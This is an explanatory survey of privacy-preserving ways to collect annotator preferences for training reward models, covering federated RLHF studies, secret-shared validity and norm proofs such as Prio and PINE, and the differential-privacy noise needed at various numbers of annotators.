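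The second task was question answering, with the 200 clients simulated by splitting a Reddit dataset that used upvotes as a proxy for preferences. Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 2.4% to at most 4.6%. Neither task included a selector trained on the pooled labels, so the results show that federated training can improve a model, but not how much accuracy is lost by keeping the labels separate.

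*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 34 real annotators from the same kind of summarisation data and 40 simulated clients, ten in each of four groups with conflicting tastes, such as simple or PhD-level answers. After 200 rounds, the averaged reward model predicted the simulated clients' choices 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. After ten more training steps on each client's own data, accuracy rose to 93.5%, slightly above the 91.5% for models that began with pooled data from a single group.

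Hiding the data didn't cause the coin-toss result, because a model trained on everyone's pooled labels scored the same. A developer with the labels could find out what did cause it, but a sum close to zero looks the same whether annotators are indifferent or sharply divided. To deal with unequal groups, Kim and colleagues cluster clients by preference and sample the groups more evenly. FedBiscuit also clusters clients, using each client's report of how well every selector fits its data. Both methods give the server information about individual clients that the proposal is meant to hide.

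In other work, each client is a whole population. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a model to predict how groups in the Pew Research Center's international surveys would answer questions. It converged in 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 passes through the data for centralised training, and scored about 4% better on alignment. The researchers call this 46% faster, but each round included six local passes, so the groups did about three times as much training in total as the centralised version.

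*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, compares ways of combining feedback. Each client is a country that scores the model's answers and returns the scores instead of a model update. The server takes the minimum, maximum or average score, or uses an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. It receives each country's scores separately, which the minimum and maximum require because neither can be computed from a sum.

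Plain averaging, which needs only a sum, performed about as well as the adaptive rule in one test of ranking survey answers. Averaging scored 0.58 on average across countries and 0.47 for the worst-served one, while the adaptive rule scored 0.61 and 0.45. *APPA* (2026) describes a later method by the same researchers that improved results for the worst-served group by up to 28% over averaging, so being limited to sums may be a more serious handicap in some settings.

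The 2026 work on distributed DPO is further from real annotators. Jiang used five clients, each holding a slice of 120 comparisons, for 80 rounds, and mostly measured how close training came to converging, not how good the model's answers were. Jiang and Sarkar used the same numbers of clients, comparisons and rounds, but gave each client a private adapter that never leaves its device. Accuracy on the comparisons the clients had trained on rose from 30–60% to 75–85%. This design doesn't make the uploads smaller, because clients still upload the update to the shared model.

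| Study | Clients | What each client sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Liu and colleagues, summaries | 53 annotators | Model parameters |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues, questions | 200 data slices | Model parameters |
| Kim and colleagues | 34 annotators; 40 simulated people | Model parameters |
| *PluralLLM* | Survey groups | Model parameters |
| *A Systematic Evaluation* | Countries | Scores for answers |
| *APPA* | Countries or demographic groups | Scores for answers |
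| Jiang | 5 data slices | Model parameters |
| Jiang and Sarkar | 5 data slices | Update to the shared model |

A norm bound would limit only the influence of each client as a whole. If the client is a country, the bound would not limit how far one respondent can move that country's average. Several of these systems also give more weight to clients with more data, which is the opposite of an equal cap and relies on clients to report honestly how much data they have.

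### Has anyone tested the full proposal?

None of these studies includes secret sharing or norm proofs in its method. Wu, Liu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, in which the server learns only the total, but report no experiments with it. Jiang and Sarkar limit each local gradient to a length of at most 1, but clients apply this limit on their own machines, so a malicious client could turn it off. The limit also applies to each training step rather than to the finished upload. Jiang leaves malicious clients to future work.

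As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of secret-shared norm checks on preference data, though the parts exist separately. *PINE* checks the length of hidden vectors and was designed with gradients in mind. Zhang and colleagues study privacy for all of an annotator's labels, but without the two-server cryptography. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, from August 2026, still lists privacy for a whole user as future work.

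There is no obvious reason the cryptography would fail here, because a gradient computed from preferences is a vector like any other. But nobody has measured whether the reward model would still be good enough when real annotators, some with one label and some with thousands, each have their contribution limited to the same length and noise added to it.

### What a developer loses by keeping only sums

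If a reward model starts scoring rude answers higher, a developer with an ordinary preference dataset can read the comparisons that caused this. It can also have doubtful comparisons relabelled, drop a batch collected under bad instructions, or train next year's model on the same data. A developer that keeps only sums can't do any of this, unless the sums are vote counts on a fixed list.

Even the next training step needs new contributions. In the worked example, suppose the developer moves the weights by half of the annotator's scaled contribution, from (1, 0.5) to about (0.57, 0.75). This changes the predicted probabilities, so the same three labels now give an unscaled gradient of (−1.58, 0.78) instead of (−2.08, 1.18). The developer can't calculate the new vector from the old one because the calculation needs the individual labels and features.

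The annotators' devices have to stay available after the labelling is finished. The FedBis summarisation experiment ran for 500 rounds with five of the 53 annotators in each, so the average annotator took part about 47 times. Someone who sends a contribution of length 1 in each of 47 rounds can push the model by up to 47 in total, so a cap on each round limits influence much less over a whole training run. Privacy loss also adds up over rounds.

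Jiang's experiments suggest that it helps for devices to do more work between rounds, but not to contribute late. With six local training steps per round instead of one, the final distance from a settled solution fell from about 0.87 to 0.04. When devices worked from versions of the model up to two rounds old, that distance rose from about 0.30 to 0.70. Contractors who have moved on to another job can't easily supply fresh updates.

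The aggregators could instead store secret shares of the labels and features and compute each new gradient themselves. This would free the annotators' devices from that work, but the aggregators would have to multiply hidden numbers and calculate hidden probabilities, which is much harder than adding. They would also keep every annotator's data indefinitely, and anyone who obtained both sets of shares could read it.

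FedBis offers an easier way to recover some of what is lost. Once the selector is trained, the server can use it to label any number of new responses. In the summarisation experiment, the server held about 43,000 Reddit posts for this purpose. The developer can read those labels and train several models on them. But the labels are the selector's guesses, so if poisoned votes have corrupted the selector, the labels will repeat the error, and the developer has no original judgments to check them against.

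Synthetic data could serve a similar purpose. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a way to generate artificial comparisons under differential privacy. Further processing can't weaken that guarantee, so a developer can reuse the comparisons with different training methods and language models. In a two-server system, though, the generator would itself have to learn from sums. A developer also can't learn from an artificial comparison what any real annotator saw or why they chose one response over another.

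## How can servers check the size of a contribution they cannot see?

Two aggregators that only add up shares cannot detect an invalid contribution. In the earlier voting example, an annotator who is supposed to submit 0 or 1 can submit 40 instead. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh point out that people often have a reason to cheat like this, as when an app developer wants an app to look popular.

Combining the aggregators' shares would expose the cheat, but it would also reveal everyone's honest votes. Prio uses a validity proof instead. The annotator's device has the full vote, so it can create the proof, split it into shares and send one to each aggregator.

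### Proving that a hidden vote is 0 or 1

A valid vote x must satisfy x(x − 1) = 0. Modulo a prime such as 97, only 0 and 1 do. The cheat's vote of 40 gives 40 × 39 = 1,560, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 0.

Each aggregator can add shares, or multiply them by a known constant, without talking to the other. For example, to get shares of x − 1, one aggregator subtracts 1 from its share of x. But multiplying x by x − 1 requires multiplying one aggregator's share by the other's, which neither can do alone. So the device does the multiplication, and the aggregators check its work at one random point.

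Here is the procedure for an honest vote of 1.

1. The device draws two random numbers, say 5 and 3. It uses them to define two straight lines. The line f has the value 5 at t = 0 and x at t = 1, so f(t) = 5 − 4t. The line g has the value 3 at t = 0 and x − 1 at t = 1, so g(t) = 3 − 3t.
2. The device multiplies the lines to get h(t) = 15 − 27t + 12t². At t = 1, h equals x(x − 1), which is 0 for a valid vote.
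3. The device sends each aggregator a share of the two random numbers and of the three coefficients of h. The aggregators already have shares of x, so each can now calculate its own shares of f and g.
4. The aggregators pick a random number r, which the device could not have known in advance, and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If r is 10, both sides equal 945, or 72 modulo 97.
5. The aggregators publish their shares of h(1) and check that they add up to 0.

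If the cheat follows this procedure with x = 40, h(1) is 8 and the last step exposes the invalid vote. To pass, the cheat has to send a false h that equals 0 at t = 1. That h differs from the product of f and g, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. In Prio's version of the test, at most three values of r would let the cheat through, which is about a 3% chance modulo 97. For a rule with M multiplications, the chance is at most (2M + 1) divided by the modulus. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest a modulus of around 2¹²⁸, which makes the chance negligible.

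Step 4 still requires the aggregators to multiply two hidden numbers, f(r) and g(r). They use a trick from the cryptographer Donald Beaver, for which the device supplies shares of two more random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. The aggregators publish u = f(r) − a and v = g(r) − b, which look random because a and b are random. Then

f(r) × g(r) = uv + ub + va + c

Since u and v are now public, each aggregator can calculate its share of the right-hand side by itself.

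A cheat could also lie about c to shift the result by a fixed amount. If the false h were wrong by 8 at every point, a false c could cancel the error. The aggregators therefore multiply the difference between f(r) × g(r) and h(r) by r before testing whether it is zero. The error becomes 8r, and the cheat can't choose a shift that cancels it without guessing r.

The same proof can cover a whole list of votes. The lines become curves that pass through one point for each vote, and a single random check still covers them all. The device's upload grows with the length of the list, but the servers exchange a few hundred bytes per submission however long it is. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's tests with 434 true-or-false answers, the device needed 26 milliseconds of computation and the servers averaged under 2 milliseconds per submission. A fixed list of 217 comparisons with two slots each would be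 the same size. When they summed vectors on five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower.

The draft standard by Barnes and colleagues includes a version of Prio that takes lists of yes-or-no entries and limits how many can be yes. For vote counts, this limit serves as a norm bound.

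### What a proof has to guarantee

Two of the three properties cryptographers require of a validity proof are completeness and soundness. *Completeness*, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call correctness, means that the aggregators accept a valid contribution if everyone follows the rules. *Soundness* means that honest aggregators almost always reject an invalid contribution, however the device cheats. In Prio, soundness holds even against a device with unlimited computing power.

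*Zero knowledge* means that an aggregator learns nothing about an honest contribution except that it is valid, provided the other aggregator is honest. To prove this, cryptographers describe a *simulator*, a program that produces messages just like the ones the aggregator receives, without being given the contribution. Because the messages can be produced without the contribution, they can't reveal anything about it beyond its validity.

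Soundness guarantees only that a submission follows the public rule, so an annotator who votes 1 but means 0 still passes. Completeness depends on both aggregators behaving honestly, since Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that a dishonest server can make the others reject a valid submission. That server wouldn't know what the submission contained, but if it knew which account had sent it, it could exclude chosen annotators from the total.

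### Long vectors and the wraparound problem

A gradient's entries can be any size, so the rule limits the sum of their squares to the square of the norm bound. In the earlier linear reward model example, the final vector was (−28,508, 16,056) and the bound was 32,768. The vector's squared length is 1,070,501,200, which is 3,240,624 below the limit of 1,073,741,824.

To prove that the vector is within the limit, the device can send shares of the binary digits of two numbers, the squared length and how far it is below the limit. The aggregators use the rule x(x − 1) = 0 to check that every digit is 0 or 1, and then check that these two numbers add up to the limit. Neither number can exceed the limit, because numbers written this way can't be negative. This takes 62 extra numbers, however long the vector is. The aggregators also have to check that the device calculated the squared length correctly,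 which they can do with a Prio-style proof.

All of this arithmetic is modular, so a vector that is too long can pass the check. This problem is called *wraparound*. If the modulus is 97 and the norm bound is 3, the aggregators accept any vector whose squared length modulo 97 is at most 9. A vector whose only nonzero entry is 14 has a squared length of 196, which is 2 × 97 + 2, so the aggregators see 2 and accept it, although it is almost five times too long. The vector (9, 4) also passes, because its squared length is 81 + 16 = 97, which the aggregators see as 0.

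A larger modulus makes the problem worse. Every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, so a cheat can always find four entries whose squares add up exactly to the modulus, and the aggregators would calculate the length of that vector as zero. With a modulus of about 2⁶⁴, its true length is about 2³², which is about 131,000 times a bound of 2¹⁵.

### Sharing every bit

The direct solution is to make large entries impossible. The device sends the binary digits of every entry instead of the entry itself, and the aggregators check that each digit is 0 or 1. An entry with 16 digits can't be larger than about 65,000, so the squares of even ten million entries add up to less than 2⁶⁴. The aggregators can then trust the squared length, and the norm bound is exact.

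The drawback is that each binary digit takes up as much space as a whole entry, because a share has to look like a random number between 0 and the modulus even when it hides a single bit. With a 64-bit modulus, an entry of 16 binary digits takes 16 × 64 bits instead of 64. *PINE* puts the extra communication at more than 1,500%, and the overhead of an existing implementation of Prio for federated learning at 16 times or more. A 2025–26 revision of the draft by Barnes and colleagues halved the communication for some ranges, but it still needs one number per binary digit.

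The larger share size matters little for a reward model with a thousand features, where 16 numbers per feature take up about 128 kilobytes per share. For DistilGPT-2, the 82-million-parameter language model in Jiang's experiments, each share would grow from about 650 megabytes to more than 10 gigabytes.

According to *PINE*, Prio+ lets devices send actual bits, but it has a weaker norm guarantee and the servers must first run a demanding cryptographic setup with each other. ELSA replaces that setup with extra data from the device. The device can send this data in advance, but that doesn't suit people who contribute only once.

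### Estimating the length from a few random numbers

In Talwar's 2022 protocol, the aggregators measure the vector's size themselves, so the device does not have to supply a proof. They use a *random projection*, which condenses a long vector into a short one.

Say the vector has a million entries and the aggregators want to condense it to 50. They generate 50 lists of a million random numbers. For each list, they multiply every entry of the vector by the corresponding random number and add up the results. Each aggregator can do this with its own share, because the random numbers are public. With suitable scaling, the 50 results form a vector of roughly the same length as the original, by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The aggregators add noise to their shares of the short vector. One of them then combines the shares, measures the length, and announces whether the contribution passes.

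The noise is needed because the 50 numbers would otherwise reveal something about the contribution. It is also why the vector is condensed first. To hide a vector of length 1 at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, Talwar's formula adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7.6 to each entry. Over a million entries, the noise would have a length of about 7,600 and drown out the vector. Over 50 entries, its length is about 54, or somewhat more once the formula allows for the projection lengthening some vectors.

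The aggregators can subtract the length they expect noise to add, but the noise varies randomly, so they can't reliably tell a vector of length 1 from one of length 5. According to *PINE*, the test might accept vectors 50 times as long as the bound allows, even if the operators tolerate mistakes 1% of the time. With 10,000 annotators and a bound of 1, one person could then move the average by 1/200 instead of 1/10,000.

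The protocol also replaces ordinary zero knowledge with a weaker guarantee, *differential zero knowledge*, under which an aggregator may learn a little about a contribution, within limits set by ε and δ. Talwar argues that this is reasonable because the published total leaks a little anyway. The weaker guarantee reduces the device's computation and bandwidth. The protocol doesn't need modular arithmetic, so an entry might take 8 or 16 bits, compared with at least 32 in Prio.

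### An exact test using random signs

Talwar and three colleagues later designed *PINE*, which enforces the exact bound without sharing the binary digits of every entry. It starts with the simple check of the squared length, which can still wrap around. A vector twice the allowed length fails that check because its squared length is four times the limit and far below the modulus. An invalid vector can pass only if its true squared length is at least as large as the modulus. With a bound of 2¹⁵ and a modulus of 2⁶⁴, the length of an accepted vector is either at most 32,768 or at least about 4 billion, so even a crude test can tell the two cases apart.

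For the crude test, the aggregators choose a random multiplier for each entry of the vector, which is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. They multiply each entry by its multiplier and add up the results, which gives the *dot product* of the vector and the multipliers. The device must then prove that the dot product falls inside a window around zero.

In a small example, the modulus is 97, the norm bound is 2 and the window runs from −3 to 3, although *PINE*'s proof doesn't apply to a modulus this small. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2 and is valid. Its dot product leaves the window only if all four multipliers are 1 or all four are −1, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The vector (9, 4) is invalid, but its squared length is 97, which equals 0 modulo 97. Its dot product stays inside the window only if both multipliers are 0, which has a 1 in 4 chance.

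A short vector generally gives a small dot product because the random signs make most of the terms cancel. Very long vectors usually fail the check.

Some vectors contain an entry larger than the full width of the window. If the other terms add up to a value inside the window, a multiplier of 1 or −1 on this entry pushes the total outside, which happens half the time. If they add up to a value outside the window, a multiplier of 0 leaves the total there, which also happens half the time. So the vector fails with a probability of at least one half, whatever its other entries are.

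Other very long vectors have no huge entry, so their length comes from many moderate ones. The dot product is then a sum of many small random terms, which approximately follows a bell curve. For a vector of length about 4 billion, the standard deviation is about 3 billion. A window suited to a bound of 32,768 is less than a million wide, so the dot product is unlikely to land in it. *PINE* proves that these vectors also fail the check with probability at least one half, even when the dot product wraps round.

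One test isn't enough, so the aggregators repeat it with new multipliers. If every test had to succeed, 50 tests would reduce a cheat's chance of passing to 2⁻⁵⁰. But valid vectors also fail occasionally, and an aggregator that saw which multipliers caused a failure would learn something about the vector. By default, *PINE* therefore requires only three quarters of the tests to succeed, and runs more of them to compensate. The device secretly marks which tests to ignore. It always marks exactly a quarter, even if none failed, so the number of failures stays hidden too.

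The repetitions require little communication because each produces a single number. The aggregators calculate their shares of the dot product themselves, and the device sends binary digits only for that number, not for every entry in the vector. For long vectors, most of the extra communication comes from proving the squared length, and it grows with the square root of the number of entries.

The table's comparison uses a modulus of about 2⁶⁴ and a norm bound of 2¹⁵. The *PINE* figures are for its statistical zero-knowledge version, which accepts an invalid vector with probability at most 2⁻⁵⁰ and has a privacy error of at most 2⁻⁵⁰. The percentages come from *PINE*, and the sizes are calculated from them.

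| Entries | Plain share | Added by sharing every bit | Added by *PINE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 KB | Over 1.2 MB | 22% (18 KB) |
| 100,000 | 800 KB | Over 12 MB | 3.18% (25 KB) |
| 1,000,000 | 8 MB | Over 120 MB | 0.49% (39 KB) |
| 10,000,000 | 80 MB | Over 1.2 GB | 0.13% (104 KB) |

The proof used to check the vector would increase a share of the 12,288-entry LoRA adapter update from about 98 to about 120 kilobytes. For a full DistilGPT-2 update, the proof should add less than a megabyte to the 650-megabyte share.

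A simpler version of *PINE* keeps the bound exact but offers only differential zero knowledge, at ε = 0.1. It adds 4.77%, 1.46% and 0.32% to communication for the three shorter vectors. For ten million entries it adds 12.63%, because it needs a larger modulus, which increases each entry from eight bytes to nine.

An error probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ may not be low enough in practice. In the basic protocol, the aggregators choose the multipliers after the device has committed to its vector. To avoid the extra messages, the device can instead derive the multipliers from a hash of what it is sending, using the Fiat-Shamir transform. A dishonest device can then test invalid vectors in private until one passes by chance, and submit only that one. This would take around 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about a million billion, which is a lot of computation but conceivable. *PINE* notes that operators should choose a smaller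 error probability to allow for this, and reducing it to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ roughly doubles the overhead.

An exact bound also requires the device to round carefully. If it scales a vector to the maximum length and then rounds each entry to the nearest whole number, the result may be slightly too long, and the aggregators will then reject an honest contribution. Rounding towards zero avoids this.

### Doing it with one server

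All of these protocols need two organisations that don't collude. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) argue in *Armadillo* that this is rarely realistic. A company could run both servers itself and try to isolate them, or accept the engineering and operational risk of using an outside one. Their system instead uses a single server and gets help from the participants.

Each device encrypts its vector with a short random key. Adding the encrypted vectors gives an encryption of their sum, which can be decrypted with the sum of the keys. The server can add the encrypted vectors, but it must not get the individual keys, so each device splits its key into shares for a committee of other participants. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server only the total. The server reconstructs the combined key from these totals.

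The server also has to check that the hidden vectors are within the norm bound. *Armadillo* does this using the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. If a vector's squared length is within the limit, the difference between the two is a non-negative whole number, so the device can find four whole numbers whose squares add up to it. The device then proves that these four squares and the squares of the vector's entries add up to the limit. A second, approximate proof shows that all of these numbers are small enough to avoid wraparound. The norm bound is still exact, because the approximate proof only has to rule out enormous entries.

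A round of summation takes three exchanges between server and participants, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier system. Fewer exchanges help when participants use phones and laptops, because the server has to wait at every exchange and some devices drop out each time.

The devices must do much more work, though. For a vector of about 1,000 entries, the proofs take about one second on one core of an Apple M4 chip, and the upload is 166 kilobytes. For about 16,000 entries, they take about 15 seconds, and the upload is 660 kilobytes. With *PINE*, a device would send roughly 150 kilobytes to each of two servers for a vector of that length. The tested settings also allow at most 5,000 participants and round every entry to a whole number between −6 and 6, which is much coarser than *PINE*'s 15 bits. A small linear reward model would fit, but Ma and colleagues say that very large models,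 such as large language models, are out of scope.

*Armadillo*'s privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the data. A server that breaks the protocol can trick an honest committee member into filing a complaint that exposes another participant's key share. The proof also assumes a limit on the fraction of participants who collude with the server, which the experiments set at 5%. An AI developer that hires its own annotators, or can create accounts, is well placed to exceed that limit. Two servers would better protect annotators who trust an outside organisation more than their employer.

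### Standards and deployments

Two documents from the internet standards community specify most of what a two-server system needs. VDAF, by Barnes and colleagues, defines the cryptography, and DAP, by Geoghegan and colleagues, defines the messages that devices and servers exchange. Both were still drafts in late 2026.

VDAF was nearly finished. The research group responsible for it had reached consensus on the 14 August revision, which listed only wording changes. DAP was further from completion as of its 21 October revision. Its working group had reached consensus, but the document still needed another revision and was held up by a document it cites. The group had aimed to submit DAP for publication in December 2023.

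VDAF specifies versions of Prio for counts, sums, histograms, lists of bounded numbers and lists of yes-or-no entries. These would cover vote counts on a fixed list of comparisons, but none checks a Euclidean norm. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2025) describes how *PINE* would fit into the same framework. That draft was last revised in February 2025 and expired in August 2025, and no working group had adopted it. Anyone can revive an expired draft, but a developer who wants to sum gradients currently has no maintained standard for checking their norms.

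The known deployments also involved simpler data than gradients. Mozilla tested Prio in 2018 on browser telemetry, data about how the browser is running. In 2021, Apple and Google described a related system for analytics from Exposure Notification, the Covid-19 warning system on phones. *PINE* cites both as practical uses of this approach but doesn't give the number of devices in either. Three of *PINE*'s four authors worked at Apple, and the fourth did part of the work there, but the paper estimates the resources its method would need and doesn't report a deployment.

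Before Prio, Apple and Google had deployed systems based on randomised response, according to Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh. Those systems don't need a validity proof, because the server can see each submitted value. Mozilla's test and the Exposure Notification system are better evidence that organisations can run secret-shared summation outside a laboratory. Neither shows how well it works with vectors of a million entries, or when annotators must send a new vector in every round of training.

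## How much noise does annotator privacy need, and how many annotators make it affordable?

At ε = 1, a reward model with 1,000 features needs thousands of annotators before the noise becomes small compared with what they agree on. Training over hundreds of rounds needs tens of thousands. Collecting more labels from the same people helps much less than adding people, because the noise must be large enough to hide everything one person contributed. Many published results look better, usually because they protect a single label instead of a person, or use a larger ε.

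### Why an exact total isn't private

An exact total reveals one person's contribution to anyone who knows all the others. A minimum batch size doesn't prevent this, because a developer could control 999 of 1,000 accounts. The aggregators could also expose someone by publishing two totals computed from the same labels and model, one for 1,000 annotators and one for the same group without that person.

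Even an outsider can sometimes learn about one annotator's preferences from a single total. Suppose one feature measures how much a response discusses Parkinson's disease, and only one annotator has rated responses that mention it. The total's entry for that feature then comes entirely from that annotator, and its sign shows whether they tended to prefer the responses that discussed the disease more.

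### The noise for one release

The noise has to mask the most that one annotator can change the total, so it is proportional to the norm bound B. The formula Talwar uses adds independent bell-curve noise to every entry of the total, with standard deviation

σ = 2B · √(ln(2/δ)) / ε

With a norm bound of 1, vectors with 1,000 entries, ε = 1, δ = one in a million, and a single release, σ is about 7.6, because the logarithm of 2,000,000 is about 14.5 and its square root is about 3.8. Over 1,000 entries, the noise vector has length 7.6 × √1,000 ≈ 241, while each annotator's contribution has length at most 1.

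The noise added to the total is the same size however many annotators take part, so dividing by more annotators leaves less noise in the average. That noise has length about 6.0 with 40 annotators, 0.24 with 1,000 and 0.024 with 10,000. Before noise is added, the average has length 1 only if everyone agrees completely. If that length is 0.2, the noise is 30 times as long with 40 annotators, slightly longer with 1,000, and about an eighth as long with 10,000.

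These lengths make the noise look somewhat worse than it is, because the noise is spread over 1,000 directions. Along the one direction the annotators agree on, the typical error with 1,000 people is only 7.6/1,000 = 0.0076. The developer would still move the model the right way, but also a similar distance in irrelevant directions.

Averages vary even without added noise, because annotators disagree. If contributions have length 1 and little in common, this variation has length about 1/√n for n annotators, or 0.01 for 10,000. The privacy noise shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, and the two are equal at about 58,000 annotators.

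Halving ε doubles the noise, while reducing δ to one in a billion adds only about 21%. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries in the vector. With 10,000 annotators, it would be about 0.084 for the 12,288-entry LoRA adapter and 6.9 for a full update to DistilGPT-2. The formula gives more noise than necessary. An exact calculation for bell-curve noise gives a σ of about 4.2 in the same setting, which would reduce all these lengths by about 45%.

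### Who adds it

Each aggregator adds the full amount of noise, so an honest aggregator's noise remains even if the other subtracts its own. With two aggregators, the variance doubles and the noise vector becomes √2 times as long, which gives 0.34 for 1,000 annotators and 0.034 for 10,000.

Talwar also considers splitting one dose of noise among the annotators' devices. With 10,000 devices, each would add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.076 per entry. But across all entries that noise has length 2.4, so a contribution of length 1 would typically grow to about 2.6 and fail the norm check. The aggregators would have to loosen the bound, and a dishonest annotator could then leave out the noise and send a contribution as large as the new bound allows. With 1,000 devices, the bound would have to rise to almost 8.

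Annotators who trust no server can each add a full dose of noise to their own contribution. With 10,000 annotators, the average then has noise of length 2.4, which is 100 times as much as when one dose is added to the total. Reducing it to 0.024 would take 100 million annotators. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a similar gap for reward models when only the labels are private. The extra error from privacy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels if people randomise their own, and to the number itself if a trusted party adds the noise.

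### What repeated rounds do

Cho and Sun describe the simplest accounting rule, which adds up the epsilons of successive releases. Under that rule, if 500 rounds equally share an overall ε of 1, each round gets an ε of 1/500 and needs about 500 times as much noise as a single round using the whole ε.

Bell-curve (Gaussian) noise allows a better calculation, in which we treat one person's 500 contributions as a single long vector, joined end to end. If each contribution has length at most 1, the long vector has length at most √500 ≈ 22, so 22 times the noise needed for one contribution is enough. This also holds when each round's contributions depend on earlier totals.

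The table shows the length of the noise in the average for 1,000 entries, with the same overall ε and δ throughout.

| How the noise enters | 40 annotators | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose on a single total | 6.0 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| One dose from each of two aggregators | 8.5 | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| One dose on every device | 38 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| One enlarged dose in each of 500 rounds | 135 | 5.4 | 0.54 |

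The last row looks worse than it is. If the honest average pointed the same way in every round, 500 rounds would add up to 500 times the push of one round but only 22 times the noise, and the developer would be no worse off than with one release. In practice, the honest average shrinks and changes direction as the model learns, so later rounds add as much noise as early ones but less information.

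Zhang and colleagues' method for annotator-level privacy draws a random group of annotators in each round. It needs somewhat less noise as a result, because an observer can't be sure that any particular person took part. The random draw wouldn't help against an aggregator that sees which accounts upload. A smaller group also leaves more noise in the average.

### Flipping labels at the source

Randomised response has to divide a person's ε among all their labels. With 1,000 labels and an overall ε of 1, each label is reported unchanged with probability 0.50025, so the labels the developer receives are almost random.

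*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* gives a way to count the loss. Flipping reduces the effective number of labels by the factor

((exp(ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) + 1))²

At ε = 1 per label, each label is worth 21% of an unflipped one. At ε = 0.001, it is worth about one four-millionth, so 10 million labels from 10,000 people are worth two or three unflipped ones. If each person instead kept one of their 1,000 labels at random and applied random flipping to it at ε = 1, the 10,000 remaining labels would be worth about 2,100 unflipped ones.

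*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) explains that flipping already achieves the best possible error rate for labels privatised at the source, so a cleverer way of randomising a single label wouldn't do much better. The developer still has to correct for the flips. If 60% of people prefer response A and 73% of labels survive, only about 55% of the received labels favour A. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a standard maximum-likelihood fit had an error guarantee only above a certain epsilon, even with the flipping built into the model, so they designed a corrected training objective that works at any epsilon.

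*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF* also tested flipping on a language model with a billion parameters and about 39,000 comparisons. The model's win rate was 53.8% before any preference training and 70.4% after ordinary DPO without privacy. With flipping, it was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. Some of the gap between the private and non-private results may come from the different training methods. Each ε covers only one label, so someone who supplied 100 labels at ε = 2 would have a combined ε of 200, which guarantees practically no privacy.

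### One label, one record or one person

Methods that protect a single label can use much less noise than the worked setting does. Reversing a label changes the DPO gradient along only one direction, which depends on the text and not on the annotator's choice. PrivDPO, the method introduced in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, therefore randomises the size of the update along that direction instead of adding noise to billions of parameters. It beat other private methods on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. But it does not protect the prompt or responses, and each further pass over the same labels adds to the privacy loss.

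*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) studies labels that summarise a group's survey answers. Randomised response is equally likely to pick any of the wrong labels, so the paper compares it with a method that favours labels with more support in the group, and with adding noise during training. Protecting a group's summary label is different from protecting everything one respondent said.

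Cho and Sun, who protect the whole record, froze a 2-billion-parameter language model and trained only a linear layer on top of it, using 32,000 comparisons. The resulting reward model agreed with people's choices 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The researchers take this small gain as a sign that the frozen features limited accuracy more than the noise did. Private DPO scored about 52%, close to guessing, although they measured it by the probabilities it gave each response instead of by reward scores.

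*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that Pythia-2.8B won 56.5% of comparisons after training on artificial preference data at ε = 2, but only 37.0% after training on the real data. The method shortens the vectors that represent each real comparison, groups similar comparisons, and trains a private linear reward model for each group. These models then create the artificial data by picking the best and worst of several new responses to public prompts. Noise is unlikely to have caused the improvement, since the artificial dataset also had different prompts and responses. But using vectors with fewer entries should help, because going from 1,000 entries to 50 would cut the length of the noise in the worked setting by a factor of about 4.5.

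Both of these guarantees cover one record, so they too weaken for an annotator with many records.

### Protecting all of one annotator's labels

AUP-RLHF, developed by Zhang and colleagues, protects all of an annotator's labels together but treats prompts and responses as public. In each round, the server averages each person's gradients over their labels. Random differences between labels partly cancel, so if everyone has m labels, the averages should lie within a distance of each other proportional to 1/√m. The server checks this privately, stops if the averages are too scattered, and otherwise removes outliers. It then adds noise in proportion to that distance instead of a fixed norm bound, which could reduce the noise to about a tenth with 100 labels per person.

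For n annotators and d features, leaving out constants and logarithms, the researchers give these limits on the error in the reward model's weights:

| | Error |
|---|---|
| Flipping labels, upper bound | (d/ε) · √(m/n) |
| AUP-RLHF, upper bound | d√d / (√m · n · ε) |
| Any private method, lower bound | d/√(nm) + √d / (√m · n · ε) |

More labels per person therefore make flipping worse and AUP-RLHF better. But the privacy term for AUP-RLHF is still d times as large as the one in the lower bound. With 1,000 features, that gap is too wide for a developer to use the theory to work out how many annotators they need.

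Zhang and colleagues' summarisation experiment used 1,800 annotators with 50 labels each. At ε = 3, every private method they tested made the summaries worse, losing to the starting model more often than it won. Relaxing ε to 8 raised AUP-RLHF's win rate with Gemma-2-2B from 39% to 63%, which is a useful improvement, but the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. AUP-RLHF again beat the other private methods on a sentiment task with 2,500 annotators and ten labels each.

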